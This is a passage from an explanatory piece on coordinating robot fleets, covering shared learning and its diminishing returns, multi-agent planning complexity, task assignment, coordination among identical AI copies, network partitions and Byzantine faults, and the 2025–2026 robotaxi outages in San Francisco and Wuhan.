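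Yu and colleagues let each robot continue at its own pace because making them learn in step would have been much slower. This meant that robots could be running different versions of the policy. Some robots completed 45 episodes in the day and others 222. Yu and colleagues calculated from the day's records that if every update had waited for one episode from each robot, the fleet would have collected only a third as much experience. Breakdowns affected 22 robots but took up only 1.3 per cent of the fleet's working time.

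### Different bodies and worn joints

The experiment used one model of robot, and its policy produced changes in joint angles. Such a policy does not transfer easily to a different body. Turning an elbow by 6 degrees moves the hand about 5 cm with a 50 cm forearm, but about 6 cm with a 60 cm forearm. A policy that outputs hand positions avoids this difference, but another robot may still be unable to reach the same positions, or may have three fingers instead of two.

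Even robots of the same model differ. If the angle sensor in a shoulder is wrong by one degree, the hand at the end of a 70 cm arm is 1.2 cm out of place. That hardly matters when folding a shirt, but it is more than the width of a USB-C plug. A policy can correct for the error if it sees the hand and the target, which may be why training on many slightly different robots helps. During the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their episodes, while two others using the same policy failed in most of theirs. Yu and colleagues do not establish whether the difference came from the robots, their workstations or something else.

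Training a policy on corrections from a single robot can make it perform much worse on others. When Yu and colleagues did this with a stool-assembly policy, its success rate on two other robots fell from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent. With corrections from four robots, it rose to 80.0 per cent. The policy trained on one robot's corrections had probably adapted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits.

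### Forgetting, local conditions and privacy

New training can also overwrite old skills, because the same weights serve many tasks. A policy that spends a week learning to pack phones may get worse at folding shirts. Pan and colleagues reduce this risk by giving every task an equal share of training and keeping old demonstrations at no less than 20 per cent of each task's examples. During fleet learning, Wang and colleagues adjust only the part of the policy that produces movements and leave the part that interprets images and language unchanged. Both policies stayed good at all their tasks during the few hours of training, but *SOP* says that how to keep learning new skills without forgetting old ones is an open question.

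A lesson that is useful at one site may be rarely needed or wrong elsewhere. If one shop in a hundred has a freezer door that opens to the left, its robot supplies about 1 per cent of the fleet's data, and federated averaging gives its weights about 1 per cent of the influence. The owner could train more often on such cases. For a detail that matters to only one site, it is simpler to store a note at that site or give its robot a small set of extra weights.

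Recordings from homes can also expose people's private lives, especially when people have to label the recordings. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers who labelled images for the robot vacuum maker iRobot had posted some online, including one of a woman on the toilet. The images came from test machines whose users had agreed to be recorded. Sending weights instead of images reduces this risk but does not remove it. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in 2019 that an attacker could sometimes reconstruct training images from the changes that a network computes during training.

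### What the hundredth robot adds

Yu and colleagues trained the phone-packing policy with six sizes of fleet. The last column divides each improvement by the number of robots added.

| Robots | Success (per cent) | Failures in 120 trials | Gain per added robot (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8 | 59 | – |
| 8 | 70.8 | 35 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 86.7 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 92.5 | 9 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 95.0 | 6 | 0.08 |
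| 96 | 98.3 | 2 | 0.10 |

The policy succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time before this training, so training with fleets of four and eight robots made it worse. Those fleets may have produced too few successes to cover the ways the policy failed. Above 32 robots, each extra machine added about a tenth of a percentage point. The difference between 64 and 96 robots is only four trials and could be chance. If the difference is real, it would matter to a factory, because failures would fall from 50 to 17 per thousand phones.

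Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore cannot show whether 96 robots are better than eight robots working 12 times as long. The benefit of a larger fleet also depends on the task. For arranging flowers, fleets of eight and 16 robots both succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time.

Extra robots also save time, but not in proportion to their number. In *SOP*, one robot needed 173.6 minutes to reach 80 per cent success at stocking shelves, two needed 126.5 and four 71.7. Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one, although Pan and colleagues call the speedup near-linear. The four robots together used 287 minutes of robot time, about 65 per cent more than the single robot.

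One reason for diminishing returns is that robots doing the same job soon stop meeting anything new. If an unusual situation occurs in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance that at least one of $N$ robots meets it in $m$ episodes each is

$$1-(1-p)^{Nm}.$$

With 100 episodes per robot, close to the average in the 96-robot run, a fleet of 99 will almost certainly meet a situation that occurs once in 1,000 episodes, so a hundredth robot adds almost nothing. For a situation that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, the hundredth robot raises the fleet's chance of meeting it from 62.8 to 63.2 per cent. But if that robot goes to a building where the doors open differently, it may meet something on its first day that the other 99 would never have recorded.

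## How many robots act on one plan

Fleet learning can give every robot the same policy, but the fleet still has to decide which robot fetches which box. Suppose each robot can move forwards, backwards, left or right, or wait. Ten robots then have

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

joint actions, which are the possible combinations of one choice per robot. A computer that checked a million of them a second would need almost ten seconds to plan a single move. For 20 robots it would need three years.

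Many of these combinations do not matter. If the ten robots work in separate rooms, a planner can choose for each one independently and compare only $10 \times 5 = 50$ options. Robots that share aisles, objects or jobs are harder to plan for, because the best choice for one depends on what the others do. Most practical methods therefore reduce the number of ways robots can affect one another.

### Planning for robots that know different things

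Researchers describe the general problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the robots may not see everything, and "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the robots' actions. A Dec-POMDP for $m$ robots has these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states of the world | Where every robot and box is |
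| $A^i$ | The actions open to robot $i$ | Move, lift or wait |
| $P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^m)$ | The chance that the robots' actions turn state $s$ into $s'$ | One lift in 50 drops the box |
| $\Omega^i$ | What robot $i$ can observe | The aisle in front of it |
| $O(o^1, \dots, o^m \mid a^1, \dots, a^m, s')$ | The chance of each set of observations | A camera misses a dark box |
| $R(s, a^1, \dots, a^m)$ | The reward to the whole team | One point per delivered box |

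Each robot follows a local policy $\delta^i$, which picks an action based on that robot's own observations so far. The aim is to find the local policies that together give the highest expected reward over $T$ steps:

$$\max_{\delta^1, \dots, \delta^m} \; E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^m)\right].$$

The robots share one reward, so their aims never conflict, and a designer can work out all their policies together in advance. The difficulty is that each robot has incomplete information about the others once they start.

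Suppose two robots each get one of ten sensor readings and then choose one of five actions. If they share their readings, a planner can treat each of the 100 pairs of readings separately and compare 25 pairs of actions for each, which makes 2,500 options in all. If they cannot share, each robot needs a rule that assigns an action to every reading. There are $5^{10}$ such rules per robot and about 95 trillion pairs of rules. The planner can't choose the action for each reading separately, because the best action for one robot depends on the other robot's entire rule.

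A robot with a yes-or-no sensor can have any of 1,024 observation histories after ten steps, and its policy must specify an action for each. The number of histories grows exponentially with time, and the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of histories.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; later work usually cites the 2002 version) proved that no method can avoid this difficulty in general. Even for two robots, finding the best plan is NEXP-complete. NEXP is a class of problems in which just checking a proposed solution may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and a complete problem is as hard as any in its class. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that finding a solution may in practice take double exponential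 time.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a huge square wall. Each of two robots learns one position on the wall and names a type of tile for it. The team loses a point if the robots name different tiles for the same position, or tiles that do not fit together for neighbouring positions. Since neither robot knows the other's position, they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they agree beforehand on a consistent tiling of the entire wall. Twenty binary digits per coordinate are enough to specify any position on a wall of more than a trillion tiles, so a problem with a short description can require an enormous plan. If the robots could tell each other their positions, they would only have to agree on two tiles.

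### What free communication changes

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) adds messages to this model. If sending messages carries no penalty and they arrive instantly and correctly, the robots can do no better than to share everything they observe, because a robot can always ignore extra information. Sharing everything gives all the robots the same information, so the team faces the same problem as a single planner with many bodies.

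The table shows how hard it is to find the best plan under different conditions. A computer can solve problems in P in time that grows as a fixed power of their size. It can check a solution to an NP problem that quickly but may need much longer to find one. PSPACE problems need memory that grows only as a fixed power of their size, but known methods can take exponential time.

| What the robots can observe | No communication | Free communication |
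|---|---|---|
| Each robot observes the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| The robots' observations together reveal the whole state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even together, the observations leave something hidden | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The robots observe nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

An easier planning problem does not mean better results. In the last row, the robots can't observe anything, which makes the best plan easier to find but much less useful. The classes also describe how hard it is to solve the worst cases exactly, whereas a warehouse can work well with a plan that is merely good. Even a P-complete problem can be too large to solve exactly, because its size depends on the number of states, and ten robots that can each be in any of 100 places have about $10^{20}$ arrangements.

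Messages between real robots take time and bandwidth, so a fleet can only approximate free communication. Programs running inside one data centre come closest. With any cost at all, the general problem returns to NEXP, and robots need a rule for deciding what is worth sending. The 2011 paper describes one such rule, from a system called STEAM. When a robot sees that the team has finished a job, it tells the others if

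$$\tau \, C_{mt} > C_c,$$

where $\tau$ is the chance that some of them have not noticed, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of their carrying on needlessly and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a partner will waste a minute, the message is worth sending if it costs less than six seconds of work.

### Assigning jobs and dividing the floor

The most direct way to avoid the hard problem is to send all the robots' reports to a central controller that assigns the jobs. Suppose a long aisle has box 2 at the start, robot A at 3 metres, box 1 at 5 metres and robot B at 8 metres. If the robot nearest to box 1 takes it, A travels 2 metres and B has to travel 8 metres to box 2. If A takes box 2 and B takes box 1 instead, each travels 3 metres. The total falls from 10 metres to 6, and both robots finish sooner than B would have.

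There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten jobs to ten robots, one each, but a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment that takes the least total time or energy without trying them all. The number of steps it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of robots. The method assumes that the time or energy a robot needs for a job does not depend on what the others are doing. That assumption fails if the controller sends all ten robots down the same aisle, where they can delay one another. A central controller also can't assign new jobs to robots it can't communicate with.

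An owner can make the robots more independent by giving each its own part of the floor. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the planning problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete if no robot's actions affect what another does or observes, provided their observations together reveal the whole state. But robots in a quiet area then stand idle while those in a busy one fall behind. If one of two robots has 90 jobs and the other has ten, they need the time of 90 jobs to finish. Sharing the work equally would reduce that to 50, if the robots did not get in each other's way.

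### Reserving paths and holding auctions

Robots that share a floor can avoid collisions by reserving space. In the simplest scheme, a robot requests the next square and waits if another robot has reserved it, much as Ocado's controller clears each robot to move. This prevents collisions but not deadlock. If two robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle, each holds the square the other needs, and both will wait forever. One-way aisles prevent this, and so does reserving a whole route in advance, with a time for every square.

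Prioritised planning makes such reservations one robot at a time. The first robot takes its shortest route, and each later robot plans around the routes already reserved. This is fast, but an early robot can block a later one when a slightly longer route would have left the way clear. Conflict-based search plans every route separately and looks for the first collision. It then considers two cases, one in which one robot must avoid that square at that moment and one in which the other must, and repeats this until it finds the shortest set of routes without collisions. The number of cases can double with each collision, so 20 collisions could produce about a million. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon's robotics division, reports that methods of this kind often do well with simplified robots but struggle with machines that take time to accelerate and turn.

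In an auction, each robot calculates a bid for a job, such as the distance it would have to travel, and sends only that number. The job goes to the lowest bidder. This needs very little bandwidth, and bids can reflect information the controller may lack, such as a weak battery. But an auction that sells one job at a time can lead to the same poor assignment as the nearest-robot rule. If box 1 in the example comes up first, A wins it with a bid of 2 metres, and B is left with the 8-metre trip. Robots can avoid this by bidding on combinations of jobs, but ten jobs form 1,023 combinations.

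### Amazon's DeepFleet

In Amazon's warehouses, a central coordinator gives mobile robots their tasks, such as carrying shelves of goods to workstations. In 2025, when Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot, it also announced DeepFleet, a set of four AI models that predict how the robots will move. A slow robot at a junction can hold up dozens of others, but a controller that predicts the traffic jam can send robots another way. Amazon says that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power.

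The four models differ mainly in how they represent the warehouse. The robot-centric model predicts each robot's next action from its recent history, the 30 nearest robots and the 100 nearest places and objects. The robot-floor model combines each robot's history with information about the whole floor. The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which every place is one pixel. The graph-floor model treats the floor as a network of places linked by the movements that robots can make.

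Amazon tested the models on seven days of data from each of seven floors that it had left out of training. Each model predicted 60 seconds of movement. Position error is the average distance between the predicted and real paths, after an adjustment for timing. Congestion error is the relative error in the predicted share of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way. If the actual share is 20 per cent, a congestion error of 10 per cent means that the model predicts 18 or 22 per cent.

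| Model | Weights (millions) | Position error (metres) | Congestion error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| Graph-floor | 13 | 10.8 | 14.2 |
| Robot-floor | 840 | 16.1 | 9.6 |
| Image-floor | 900 | 25.0 | 186.6 |

The robot-centric model did best on both measures, although it considers only each robot's neighbourhood. Predicting a whole fleet well may therefore not require relating every robot to everything on the floor, which is encouraging for very large fleets. The robot-floor model was better, however, at predicting when robots would load and unload. The models also differed in size and in training data, which ranged from about 700,000 robot-hours for the robot-floor model to 5 million for the robot-centric one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their designs.

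The tests in *DeepFleet* measure prediction, so they do not support Amazon's best-known claim, that DeepFleet cuts the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. Amazon's announcement does not explain how the company measured that figure and gives it mostly in the future tense. A later Amazon article says DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and raises efficiency by 10 per cent, but ends by describing task assignment as a longer-term goal, to follow congestion forecasts.

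The saving, if real, would be valuable. If robots spent all their time travelling, a 10 per cent cut in travel time would let a million robots do the work of about 1.11 million. If they spent half their time travelling and the rest loading or waiting, the same cut would let them do the work of about 1.05 million.

### Training together and acting apart

Robots can also learn to coordinate before they start work. During training, a program with access to every robot's observations scores their joint actions, while each robot's policy learns to act on that robot's observations alone. The owner then discards the scoring program and runs only the policies. Two robots might learn this way that the one with the heavier load enters a narrow aisle first. They can follow this rule without exchanging messages, as long as each can see the other's load.

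Such rules can be arbitrary. Another group of robots might learn that the lighter load goes first, and a mixed team would then block the aisle. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues showed in 2020 that randomising arbitrary details during training makes robots less likely to depend on conventions that other teams do not share. Robots running copies of one policy need this less because they already share conventions.

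Rules learned in training do not cover everything, so a robot may also have to predict its partner's actions from its partner's movements. Figure says it has demonstrated this with two of its humanoids. In a May 2026 video accompanying Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, the two robots open doors, hang up clothes, take out rubbish and make a bed together in under two minutes. Abdullahi (2026) identifies them as Figure 03s in *Figure’s Humanoid Robots Tidy a Bedroom, Hinting at Bigger Home Automation Leap*.

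According to Figure, both robots run the same VLA, Helix-02, and each infers the other's intentions from its movements, without messages between them, a shared planner or a central coordinator. Making the bed is a demanding test because a duvet has no fixed shape or obvious boundary between the robots' halves, and each robot has to adjust when the other pulls.

If the description is accurate, the video shows that two copies of one policy can complete a joint task without exchanging messages. It can't show how often they succeed, and Figure doesn't report the number of attempts or the failure rate. Viewers cannot tell whether the robots had practised in that room with that bed, or how much the task would change if the furniture moved.

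A video also cannot establish that the robots infer each other's intentions. Each robot could have learned only to pull its side of the duvet until it looks flat, and the two would still appear to cooperate. A better test would have one robot stop halfway, go to the wrong corner or hold the duvet without pulling. If the other robot changed its plan before the duvet moved, it would have to be responding to its partner. Repeating the test many times, with a person in place of one robot in some trials, would also show whether the skill depends on having an identical partner.

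### Do identical copies coordinate automatically?

Copies of one AI think alike, which helps when they should all do the same thing but can hinder them when they should do different things. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two agents who must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. Two copies with the same favourite number would win every time. But if two robots must pick up different cups, having the same favourite would lead both to reach for the same cup.

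*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with copies of a language model in simulated tasks. In one task, two copies had ten steps to collect eight balls. They chose at the same moment and could not communicate. In the competitive version, a copy got a ball only if the other chose a different one. In the cooperative version, both had to choose the same ball.

With random sampling turned off, the copies never completed the competitive version. They chose the same ball, noticed the collision, reasoned about it the same way and collided again. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels did not specify which balls belonged to which copy.

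Language models normally choose their words partly at random, which can separate the copies. But if $N$ copies choose independently among $K$ targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{n}{K}\right).$$

Two copies choosing randomly among eight balls avoid a collision on the first step at most 87.5 per cent of the time. Their chance of collecting all eight in the minimum four steps is at most 27 per cent, because collisions become more likely as the balls run out. Ten copies choosing among ten jobs would all choose different jobs only about once in 2,800 attempts. Randomness also makes the cooperative version harder, because two copies that are equally likely to choose any of eight balls agree only one time in eight.

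Copies can also try to predict each other by running their own policy on their partner's situation, an advantage that robots with different AIs do not have. But the prediction is only as good as the robot's knowledge of what its partner observes. Helix-02, for example, takes input from cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and the positions of the robot's own joints, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. A robot on one side of the bed does not see its partner's view or feel how hard the duvet is pulling on its partner's hands.

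Copies can mispredict each other even when they have identical information. If two copies need different cups and each expects the other to take the red one, both take the blue one. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, copies predicted their partner's choice correctly more than 90 per cent of the time when they had to choose the same ball, but only about 30 per cent when they had to choose different ones.

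In Yuan and colleagues' own solution, each copy works out from the scene whether a target needs one agent, several at once or several in turn. It then divides the work for the whole team and takes the part for its role. For instance, both copies might decide that the Leader starts with the leftmost ball and the Follower with the rightmost. On a mixture of competitive and cooperative tasks, this method had a success rate of 99.6 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent for prediction.

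All the copies in this test received the same description of the scene, which real robots rarely do. When two robots face each other across a table, the leftmost ball for one is the rightmost for the other. That may help if they need to take different balls, since each can take the one on its left, but it causes trouble if they have to lift the same one. On the bed, different views may partly explain why the robots did not both reach for the same corner.

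*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found the same pattern. Copies of one model did well in games that rewarded making the same choice and badly in games that rewarded making different ones. Knowing that the partner was a copy could make the second kind of game harder. Success also depended on the number of actions available. The model DeepSeek-R1 14B had an advantage in nearly every type of game with two actions, but in only one type with three.

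Robots that run different models may still make the same choice. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that pairs of different language models chose the same option 37 per cent of the time in a simple picking task, compared with 14 per cent for pairs of people. An owner can more reliably get robots to make different choices by giving each a number and a rule that uses it, such as "robot 3 takes the third box from the door".

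### When a team does better than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of teams with single agents, where an agent is a language model that can use tools and act over many steps. It used software tasks and tested 260 combinations of language model, task and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so any benefit of teams had to come from how they organised the work.

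The teams had four structures. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. Centralised teams had one agent that divided the task and checked the results. Members of decentralised teams discussed the task among themselves. Hybrid teams had a coordinating agent and some direct discussion between members. The table compares the average scores of the best and worst structures with that of a single agent.

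| Task | Best team (per cent) | Worst team (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81 | +57 |
| Finding information on the web | +9 | −35 |
| Common office tasks | +6 | −11 |
| Fixing software | −2 | −15 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39 | −70 |

Financial analysis suited teams because the agents could study different sources at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that all the agents could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Messages between the agents took up computing that they could have used for the task.

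Kim and colleagues put the overhead at 58 per cent of a single agent's work for independent agents, 285 per cent for centralised teams and 515 per cent for hybrid teams. Checking by a coordinator still helped. By one measure, independent teams multiplied the extra work caused by errors by 17.2, while centralised teams multiplied it by 4.4. The effect on results was much smaller. By the corresponding measure for whole tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

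Adding agents usually made results worse when a single agent succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. If that holds for newer models, teams will become less useful as single agents improve. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The software tests used only 20 problems per combination. Kim and colleagues' formula for predicting scores explained only 37 per cent of the variation in new cases, but it picked the best structure for 87 per cent of them.

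Larger teams have more of the same problems. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of teams of AI programmers, cites earlier research that attributed the limits of large teams to repeated work, too little variety and rising coordination overhead. If every agent has to keep in touch with every other, ten agents have 45 connections to maintain and 100 have 4,950.

Unlike these teams, a robot fleet gains a pair of hands with each new member, and it does not need another planner if one model divides the work, as KinetIQ's fleet layer does. The Minecraft results suggest giving closely dependent steps to one robot, and the financial results suggest dividing work that can be done in parallel among several robots.

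## What happens when links fail and copies diverge

A joint plan depends on messages, and networks sometimes lose them. A partition is a break in communication that splits a fleet into groups that cannot reach each other.

Suppose two hospital robots, A and B, can each give a patient the medicine due at eight o'clock. They each keep a copy of a shared record, which reads "not given". At 7:59 they lose contact. At eight, A gives the dose and updates its own copy. When B arrives at 8:05, its copy still reads "not given", as it would if A had broken down in the lift. The patient may get two doses if B gives the medicine, or none if it waits. A cleverer AI would not help, because B has the same information whether or not A gave the dose.

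### The CAP theorem

The computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch proved this in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, and the result is called the CAP theorem after the three properties' initials. Consistency means anyone who reads a record gets the latest completed change, as if only one copy existed. Availability means every request to a working machine eventually gets an answer. Partition tolerance means the other two guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

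The proof works like the hospital example. It splits the machines into two groups and assumes the network loses every message between them. Someone changes the record in the first group, which must confirm the change without hearing from the second. Someone else then reads the record in the second group, which must also answer. The second group hasn't received the change, so it can only return the old value, which breaks consistency.

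Any wireless fleet will have partitions, so its designer has to decide whether to give up consistency or availability during one. Clocks make the choice easier. Without them, a robot cannot distinguish a lost message from a late one, and Gilbert and Lynch show that an always-available system then cannot guarantee consistency even when every message arrives. Suppose the robots do have clocks, messages take at most 50 milliseconds, and the other machine needs at most 20 to process one. A robot that has no reply after $2 \times 50 + 20 = 120$ milliseconds can conclude that a message was lost, but not whether it was the request or the reply.

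The theorem applies to records that machines can update only by exchanging messages, but robots can also observe their surroundings. If A leaves a mark on the patient's wristband, B can read it without a network. The mark is a message by another route, so the partition is no longer complete. The method fails if A breaks down after giving the dose but before making the mark.

### Leases, majorities, mergeable records and safe stops

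A lease gives one robot the exclusive right to do something for a limited time. A central controller might let A give the dose from 8:00 to 8:10. If the controller loses contact with A, it waits until 8:10, plus a small margin in case their clocks differ, and then gives the right to B. The two robots can never hold the right at once, even though the controller can't tell A to stop. However, B may have to wait up to about ten minutes. A shorter lease reduces the wait, but A then has to renew it more often, and a brief dropout can interrupt its work.

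Leases suit a lift or a narrow aisle, where only the current user matters. They only partly solve the dose problem, because at 8:10 B can be sure that A will not give the dose later, but A may already have given it. A could register its intention with the controller before acting, and B would then not give the dose. But if A broke down between registering and acting, the patient would get nothing. The designer has to choose the less harmful error. With a strong painkiller, a missed dose is probably safer than a double dose, while with water, a second glass is probably better than none.

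Majority agreement removes the dependence on one controller. Five computers might each keep the record, with a change counting only when three have confirmed it. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so two conflicting changes cannot both succeed. In general, $2f+1$ computers can keep working when $f$ are unreachable. If a partition leaves three on one side and two on the other, the three continue and the two must stop changing the record, even if the patient is on their side. A split into two, two and one stops all five. With only robots A and B, a majority means both, so any break in the link between them stops both from changing the record.

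Mergeable records let every part of the fleet keep working while a link is down. For example, robots A and B might each count their own deliveries and store the latest count received from the other. A has 5 for itself and 2 for B, while B has 3 for A and 4 for itself. When they reconnect, they take the higher number for each robot, 5 and 4, and both get a total of 9. The order in which the messages arrive makes no difference. Computer scientists call such structures conflict-free replicated data types. They cannot enforce a limit during the break, however. If A gives a patient a dose at 8:00 and B, unaware of this, gives it again at 8:05, the merged record will correctly show both doses, but only after the patient has had an overdose.

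Records that do not merge this easily can still recover within a known time. Gilbert and Lynch describe a central machine that numbers every change and keeps resending it until all the others confirm receipt. During a break, machines answer with the newest value they have. Once messages have flowed without loss for a set period, every machine returns a value at least as new as the last one written before that period began.

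Finally, a robot that loses contact can stop. Its work then goes unfinished, and stopping prevents conflicting actions only if every other robot that might act also stops. Stopping is also safe only in some situations. A robot vacuum cleaner can stop almost anywhere, but a robot that stops while helping a patient out of bed may cause the patient to fall.

### When some members report falsely

These methods assume that robots may stop sending messages but do not send false reports. A damaged sensor, a software error or an attacker can cause false reports. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed that a group needs at least $3f+1$ members to be sure of agreement if up to $f$ of them may report falsely.

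A group of three copies is too small to tolerate one faulty member. Suppose A is faulty and tells B that the patient has had the dose, but tells C that the patient has not. B accurately passes A's report on to C. C now has two conflicting reports and can't tell which copy is faulty, because it would have received the same reports if A were working correctly and B had changed the message.

A count of replies gives the general rule for networks where messages can be late. In a group of $n$, the $f$ faulty members might never answer, so each member has to decide after $n-f$ replies. Any two sets of $n-f$ members overlap in at least $n-2f$. Up to $f$ of those may have given each side a different story, so the overlap must include at least one more:

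$$n - 2f \ge f + 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n \ge 3f + 1.$$

A fleet therefore needs four members to tolerate one that sends false reports, and 31 to tolerate ten. It needs fewer if messages carry signatures that can't be forged and arrive within a known time. Reaching agreement can also take a lot of traffic, since 100 members that all report to one another send 9,900 messages per round.

The rule is useful only if $f$ stays small. If an attacker finds a way into one robot and the other 99 run the same software, $f$ could soon be 100.

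### The San Francisco power cut

A large fleet can stall even when its network still works. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike" and a backlog formed.

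In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, about 1.9 per car. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

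A queue of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 38 arrive each minute, most cars get a prompt reply. If 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, so after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting and the last will wait two and a half minutes. Each stationary car also slows the traffic behind it, which may include other Waymos. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that staff who treat each car as independent may struggle to clear them in the right order.

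*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on the city. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew. Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, including a 53-minute call spent mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new trips but did not move cars that were already stuck.

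Some of the published numbers conflict. SFCTA, the city's transport planning body, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops (1,593) instead of cars (829). SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while SFMTA found at least four such incidents and considers its own records incomplete.

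The evidence points more to a shortage of people answering requests than to a broken link. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also affected mobile networks, which may have made matters worse, but Waymo blames the backlog of requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. But a late answer has the same effect on a waiting car as a lost one, and Waymo had designed its cars to wait for as long as the answer took.

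Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, where the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", one of its directors said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The cars then decide for themselves and the centre only has to send one fact, which takes far less capacity than answering every car, but the cars still need a working link to receive it. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants the government to require backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Outsiders can't judge whether Waymo has enough staff, because it declined at a hearing in March to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

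### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

Another fleet stalled in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. More than 100 robotaxis from the internet company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

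Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, attributes the stops to a loss of contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which made each car follow its "minimum risk" strategy and stop where it was. The article gives no source for this, so the cause remains uncertain. If it is right, the cars behaved as designed, and the design was at fault. A single car stopped in its lane is a hazard that other drivers can usually get around, but a hundred stopping together can close main roads and delay the people sent to move them.

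China stopped issuing new licences for such cars after the failure, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) describes their return in July. According to 凤凰网, a proposed national standard would require a car to carry out a reasonable manoeuvre with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. To pull over safely, a car needs enough computing on board to find a gap in traffic and a place to stop. A fleet that has moved all its perception to a server to save money or battery power could not comply.

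Waymo had trouble again on 4 July 2026, when holiday traffic stranded some of its cars and some of their batteries ran flat (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). Better handling of dark signals would not have prevented this. Like the earlier trouble, it came from an event that affected many cars at once.

### Faults that every copy shares

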